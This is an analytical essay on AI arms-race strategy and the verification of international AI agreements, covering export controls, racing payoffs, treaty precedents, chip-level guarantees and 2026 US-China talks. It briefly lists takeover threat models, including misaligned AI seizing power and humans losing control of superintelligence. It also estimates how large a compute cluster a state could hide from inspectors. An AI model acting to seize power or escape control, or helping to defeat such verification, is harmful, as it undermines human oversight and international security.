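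The strongest part of Amodei's argument is that a lead gives a country time to be careful. Suppose export controls put the United States three years ahead of China, and it wants to finish at least one year ahead. It can spend two years testing its systems and fixing their faults. With no lead, every month of extra testing could let China finish first. But the American companies could still use up those two years racing each other, so Amodei wants common laws and industry standards to restrain them. He admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals of this kind.

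Amodei also argues that democracies should use AI for national defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. Democracies may find this limit hard to keep. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that several American police departments have used predictive policing systems, and that authoritarian practices are not confined to authoritarian regimes. Once democracies have restrained themselves, Amodei wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, with some treated as crimes against humanity.

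It is less clear what would happen to the autocracies. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to be able to weaken them from inside. He also suggests that powerful AI may make autocracy unacceptable, much as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a milder settlement, in which rivals accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, they get a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody will interfere in their affairs. Beijing would have more reason to accept this offer, but the Chinese people would remain under the same government. Amodei's approach might do more for them, but it gives their rulers a stronger reason to resist.

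### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race would harm even the likely winner. It defines racing as making frontier AI policy mainly about reaching AGI before anyone else. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Amodei's plan fits this definition only partly, because he wants to use some of the lead to proceed more cautiously.

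Supporters of racing to build AGI assume that it is possible soon, that whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that other countries are racing or soon will be. They also argue that AGI could bring enormous benefits, so it would be better to have it sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced models both to study and to help with their work.

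Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the four assumptions at first and argue that racing is still too dangerous. They describe five routes to a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- Someone uses an obedient AI to seize the world.
- A country starts a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
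- Competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI, until they no longer have any control.

Alignment, which means making AI do what its designers intend, deals with only the first of these. The others also require laws, treaties and stronger institutions, which take time. A race would hurt technical safety work too. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. A test that shows a model is dangerous is also of little use if the developer cannot stop without falling behind its rivals.

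Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner would dominate. An AI system at "level 30" might defeat rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29, so the leader would need a large gap. Rivals could keep the gap small by stealing models or sabotaging the leader's project. They place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, while stopping the best-resourced state attackers takes level 5. AI that rapidly improved itself might still open up a large gap, but it would also be harder to control, and if the leader lost control of it, no government would have the advantage.

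They summarise each stage of the argument by giving a country a payoff for each outcome.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | The country races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

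*Payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who intend them mainly to show which outcomes are better than others.*

In the first row, the country does better by racing whether or not its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would be better off if neither did. In the last row, the country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

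The third row shows a weakness in the argument. Racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races. Doubts about the dangers and rewards of a race are therefore not enough to make restraint the better choice. The conclusion depends on the gains from cooperation in the last row, such as joint safety research and enforceable rules. If that row's numbers are taken literally, restraint is better when the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in three (5*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*)).

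Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They note that some of the dangers, such as human extinction, might be much worse than a rival's victory. If a shared race is worse than losing alone, its payoff should be below 0, and a country should hold back even against a rival that will never stop. Someone who considers a permanent foreign dictatorship as bad as extinction would disagree. Much of the dispute depends on how bad and how likely people think each disaster is.

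### Would seeking a lead start the race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their models. A country that started racing could therefore lead its rival to race too.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the same argument about the United States and China. They write in October 2026 that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese bid for dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has loosened its controls on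 some advanced chips.

Their "triple risk" is that the United States could provoke a race and lose it, that the race could lead to war, and that humanity could lose control of superintelligent AI. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third could leave every country worse off, including the winner.

Rendall and colleagues also reply to Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to build a large lead and then "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. His plan requires China not to attack before the United States finishes. Beijing would then have to accept American safety rules, or the United States would have to disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. The plan also relies on Washington to prioritize safety, and they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also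 empower a dictator inside the United States. These objections are stronger against a plan for monopoly than against export controls alone, which can slow China without giving anyone control of the world.

An authoritarian government may also have no wish to rule the world. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than 35 years without trying to conquer Europe. If China's leaders mainly want to stay in power at home, an American attempt to gain predominance threatens what they value most and could make a cautious rival desperate. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

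Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that a government's aims may change much faster than anyone can build chip factories. China already claims Taiwan, and its leaders might want more if nobody could resist them. Public statements are also weak evidence, because a government racing in secret would have reason to deny it. Amodei's concern extends beyond conquest, since he thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI.

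Rendall and colleagues suggest, among other proposals, that the United States could share methods for keeping AI under control even without an agreement or knowledge of what Beijing wants, since no state benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, better control over AI would also help a dictator who wanted machines that always obeyed him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a lower risk of AI taking power for itself may mean a higher risk of people misusing it.

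### Spreading AI more widely

If dictatorships would last because ordinary people had no powerful AI, one answer is to give people access to it. Orwell thought that only a method of fighting that did not depend on huge industrial plants might reverse the trend towards fewer and fewer great powers. AI fits this description only partly, because training an advanced model takes enormous datacentres but copying a finished one costs almost nothing. Small countries, courts, newspapers and opposition parties could use copies to check what a government was doing.

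Dissidents with the same AI model as their government would still be much weaker if the government had more chips. With a million times as much computing power, it could run about a million times as many copies.

The main objection is that the same models would help people cause mass destruction. Amodei is especially worried about biological weapons, because a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment take a great deal of organisation. When many groups have a dangerous technology, the least careful one can determine what happens to everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 52 per cent (1 − 0.99⁷²).

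*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely shared AI is automatically safe. Safety depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold those who make them to account. A country could therefore spread control over a system without giving everyone a copy. It could keep the model in a guarded datacentre, let the public use a version that refused to help with weapons, and require courts and parliament to approve the most dangerous uses. This would keep the model away from terrorists, but whoever guarded the datacentre could still cut off everyone else.

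Countries could also build AGI together. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes increasingly demanding steps towards open, shared development, until no rational state would prefer to work alone in secret. This would remove the main reason to race. But anyone who seized a single international project could gain power over the whole world. Having several projects would avoid that danger, but governments would again worry about falling behind.

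## Could verified agreements keep the deterrent and the balance intact?

Rival states have used treaties to protect nuclear deterrence before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles, and they later let each other's inspectors count warheads. An agreement on AI could stop any country from getting too far ahead, or ban systems that would let one country disarm the others. But each government would want proof that its rivals were complying, and AI systems are harder to count than missiles.

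### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit how capable AI becomes, which military systems states build, or what they use AI for.

| Target of the limit | Example of a rule | What inspectors would count or observe | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of more capable AI | No training run above an agreed amount of computation | AI chips, data centres, electricity use, records of training | Better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips |
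| Military systems that threaten a second strike | No interceptors in orbit, a cap on radar satellites, no seabed sensors in a rival's patrol areas | Rocket launches, satellites, radars, ships that lay cables | Better software for existing sensors |
| Particular uses of AI | A person must approve every nuclear launch | Command procedures, exercises, software in weapons and command posts | Changes made after the inspectors leave |

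Limits on military systems are easiest to check when the system has to be large. Other countries would see the rocket launches for an orbital missile shield long before it was ready. Limits on tracking satellites are harder to check, because a radar satellite that can follow missile trucks can also map floods. Seabed sensors are out of sight, though navies can watch the ships that install them.

Rules about how AI is used are the hardest to check. An inspector could watch an exercise and see an officer approve each order, but could not tell whether that officer would question a machine's advice in a real war.

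### Lessons from earlier treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower 100 interceptors at each of two sites, which the two governments cut to one site in 1974. It also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with these or hide anything from them. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty did not allow such a radar so far from the Soviet border. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Satellites could therefore catch a large violation, but resolving this one took years.

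The ABM Treaty was weaker against new inventions. Its negotiators could not describe future defences in detail, so they agreed to discuss any that relied on new physical principles. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that this wording allowed it to test space-based lasers. The United States left the treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. An agreement on AI would have to cope with new inventions far more often.

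New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried. The host country would open the missile's nose with a cover over each warhead, so the inspectors could count the covered objects without seeing the warheads' design.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent test, because no measurement reliably shows what harm a model might do. This is true of a model's abilities and aims, but inspectors can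 physically measure the chips and electricity used to train it.

### What has replaced New START

*Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) points out that New START's expiry in February 2026 left the American and Russian arsenals without legal limits. Nothing binding has replaced the treaty. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

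President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. On 19 November 2026 he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, at the first summit of the three leaders. They repeated the 1985 declaration by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and their statement did not mention cutting arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level meetings and a way for the three countries to communicate in a crisis.

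China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first. It has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs, as The Times of Israel's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* explains. A freeze would keep China permanently behind, and an equal limit would either let it build thousands more weapons or require the other two to give up most of theirs.

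Missile defence makes an agreement harder still. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile shield. A shield that could stop 100 warheads would stop about 6 per cent of an arsenal of 1,550, but a third of an arsenal of 300. Countries are therefore unlikely to make deep cuts while a rival is free to build a national shield. A new treaty would probably have to limit interceptors as well as warheads.

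### Six ways to check on AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer had described its known computing accurately and had no hidden computing. Based on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, the paper describes six layers of verification that could do both.

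| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of its work | Some features exist, but not secure enough to use between rivals |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record data passing between chips | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but still have to develop them |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work on trusted computers | The analysis has unsolved problems |
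| Whistleblowers | Staff privately report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use |

*Adapted from Baker and colleagues.*

The methods based on people are the most ready, but it is unclear how well they would work. States could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but many of these solutions have yet to be built or tested. Their study is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues also expect rivals to be able to verify many kinds of AI agreement eventually, after much more research and development, in another 2025 report, *Verification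 for International AI Governance*, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Combining methods would help. If each of the six methods had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the three that rely on people would together expose it about 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³), and all six about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). But the methods may not fail independently. A government that uses AI to monitor its own officials could silence whistleblowers and coach staff before interviews, so the methods that are ready now might work worst against the most repressive states.

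### How small a cluster could a state hide?

Inspectors could start by counting chips at the factories. Few factories can produce the most advanced chips, and no country has the whole supply chain. An international register could record each new chip and the data centre that received it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend a register like this, which would also list chip factories and data centres.

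Power use could reveal a very large secret data centre, but a smaller one would be easier to hide. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that xAI's Colossus data centre used about 300 megawatts to run 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. A hidden cluster of 10,000 similar chips would therefore need about 15 megawatts, roughly as much as a large factory. Satellites might detect its cooling equipment or power lines, but analysts could easily mistake it for an ordinary industrial site, and its owner could split it among several buildings.

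A hidden cluster of this size could still train a useful military model or run one that someone else had trained. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic average for the type in Colossus, 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more computation than this is presumed to pose a systemic risk. All of Colossus could do the same work in a day and a half, so the hidden cluster would be far behind a leading developer.

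A country could also hide the same number of chips among those it had declared. Inspectors might compare a data centre's declared work with an estimate based on its power use. If that estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, a site with 200,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000. Or if a country reported that half a per cent of its 2 million registered chips had been lost or scrapped, the report might be true, or those 10,000 chips might be running in a secret facility.

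Verification is therefore much better at stopping a state from secretly building the world's largest AI project than at eliminating all secret AI. That could be enough for an agreement meant to prevent a runaway lead, provided the largest permitted projects stayed well ahead of anything a state could hide.

### Chips that report on themselves

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would be a security processor attached to an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could prove certain facts about the chip's work, such as how much computation went into a training run, without revealing the model or its data. A stricter version could block work that broke agreed rules.

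Rivals would need to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build a security processor and put both into every device. Each device would shut down if its two processors' outputs disagreed. An international body could also examine one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices were sabotaged, the chance of examining at least one of them would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For 10,000, it would be more than 99.9 per cent. Inspectors would still have to recognise the sabotage.

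Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of assurance that states could give each other with these devices.

**Agreements could aim to keep the balance of power from shifting much.** States could limit the computing power used to train a model, the total number of chips in data centres, or models' scores on tests of ability. They could also share their best models, which other countries would run on sealed chips so that nobody could copy them. More drastically, each bloc could have the power to switch off much of the others' AI computing. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less violent version of MAIM, since a lagging state could use it to demand a slowdown without bombing anything.

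States could agree that none of them will use AI to undermine another's nuclear deterrent. The state leading in AI could still keep most of the economic benefits of its lead. States could ban known threats to deterrence, such as advanced missile defences, without any new hardware, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. Ruling out unknown threats would mean monitoring a country's entire research system. That might be possible if AI running on sealed chips eventually did most of the research, but it would be very intrusive.

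The leader would prefer to promise only to leave other countries' deterrents alone. The follower has good reason to ask for more, because by the time someone discovered an unexpected way to find submarines, the follower might be too far behind to insist on a new rule. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press early for limits on the balance of power, while they still have military and economic leverage.

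### Algorithms cannot be counted

A limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in the hidden cluster could match what 200,000 do today in a little under three years (log₂20 × 8 ≈ 35 months). States would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each reduction.

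Limiting the total number of chips would address more of the problem, because AI systems need chips to search for better algorithms as well as to run them. If two countries have equal numbers of chips and one is eight months ahead in algorithms, its advantage is equivalent to having twice as much computing power. If it also had ten times as many chips, its advantage would be twentyfold. A limit on chips could therefore keep the gap much smaller without monitoring algorithms. A sudden discovery could still open a large gap, and the limit would not reveal it.

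### Would the leader sign?

Trump stated the leading country's objection in September 2026. He said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that both sides might sign anyway. Suppose each values the existing balance at 1 and victory in the race at 1.5, with defeat or catastrophe worth nothing. Whoever breaks the agreement first has a 75 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If the risk of catastrophe is *c*, breaking it is worth:

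(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5

This is less than 1 when *c* is above about 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Aarne and Petrie give. The agreement could therefore last even if both governments thought a catastrophe was fairly unlikely.

A confident government might give itself a 90 per cent chance of winning and value victory at 2. It would then keep to the agreement only if *c* were above about 44 per cent. If it also considered human extinction much worse than defeat, and put catastrophe at −5, that threshold would fall to about 12 per cent. The dispute over racing to AGI depends on the same judgements, and a leader who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe has little reason to sign an agreement.

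The ABM Treaty shows that a country with a technological lead may give up an advantage it doesn't expect to be able to use. American missile-defence technology was generally ahead of the Soviet Union's in 1972, but Soviet missiles could still have overwhelmed any shield the United States was able to build. A country leading in AI might make the same choice if it believed that its rival could protect its nuclear weapons at much lower cost. An agreement could also give the leading country time to test its own systems without worrying that the rival would overtake it.

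An agreement's design also affects how tempting it is to break. If chips only report what they have done, a state that catches its rival cheating can immediately resume its own work, so the cheater gains little. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to disable them could gain a lead while everyone else's chips stayed restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they consider implausible for now.

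### Software that inspectors cannot see

A government could use permitted chips to develop better software for finding missile launchers in satellite images, then run it in a secure building and deny that it existed. FlexHEGs might prove that a particular data centre had not done this work, but armed forces would be reluctant to put foreign-approved devices in their most secret facilities. Even if they accepted the devices, they could run the software on older chips.

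An agreement can still make this software less useful by limiting the number of radar satellites and leaving states free to hide their launchers with decoys, netting and tunnels. The software would then have fewer images to search and better-hidden launchers to find, so its secrecy would be less dangerous.

This conflicts with traditional arms control, which relied on making weapons easier to see. START I, signed in 1991, required Russia to keep its deployed road-mobile missiles in small declared areas except during exercises and other permitted movements. American satellites could then count them, but an AI-guided attacker would also know where to look. A future treaty could instead require owners to present their launchers for counting occasionally, at places they chose, and let them hide the launchers the rest of the time. Sealed tags with unique numbers would stop an owner from presenting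 the same launcher twice.

### Secrets

AI inspections could expose valuable secrets. Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, can be copied in hours, and a thief could then run the model without paying to train it. By contrast, an inspector who saw a warhead would still need a nuclear industry to build one. A network tap is especially risky because it records the data passing between chips.

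Inspectors could avoid this problem with an approach like the covers used on New START warheads. Both sides could guard a small group of trusted computers, which would analyse the records and release only a statement that the developer had complied. FlexHEGs would apply the same idea inside the data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this statement could be the only information that ever leaves a military site with no outside connections.

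These methods depend on security that has often failed. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a government might fear similar tampering in a verification device. Aarne and Petrie propose that the sides design the devices together and openly, and that each side must justify every choice it makes. This would take time, so early inspections would probably have to rely on interviews, power measurements and other methods that expose fewer secrets.

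### Who would control the inspectors?

A body that could switch off the world's AI chips would have enormous power. Whoever captured it might be able to paralyse rival governments, companies and armies, and create the concentration of power the agreement was meant to prevent.

Aarne and Petrie propose several protections. The devices would be installed only in specialised AI chips, so phones and personal computers would stay outside the system. Several states would have to sign any change to the rules, and small clusters could always keep working. The safest option is a body that can only check and report. A data centre could refuse its requests, and other states would then have to decide how to respond. They could resort to sabotage, stop selling chips or resume their own restricted work.

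Requiring several states to agree protects governments from each other, but does little for the people they rule. Three dictatorships could approve a rule that kept powerful AI from everyone but themselves. Verification would do more to protect freedom at home if courts, parliaments or independent auditors could use it too. Aarne and Petrie note that whoever controls the AI systems in a mostly automated military will effectively control the country, and suggest that hardware guarantees could help keep those systems under democratic civilian command.

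### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun with promises that neither can easily check. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not say how either country would verify this, or how much AI could contribute to the warnings and advice leaders receive.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due in November. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted that the announcement did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what information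 the two countries would share. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to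 keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also yet to define a major operation.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A related danger is that one government could mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. A working incident channel could help by letting the other government warn it first.

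None of these promises limits how capable AI becomes or what weapons it helps to build. Both countries could keep every promise about human control and still build systems capable of a disarming first strike, as long as a person gave the order to use them. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
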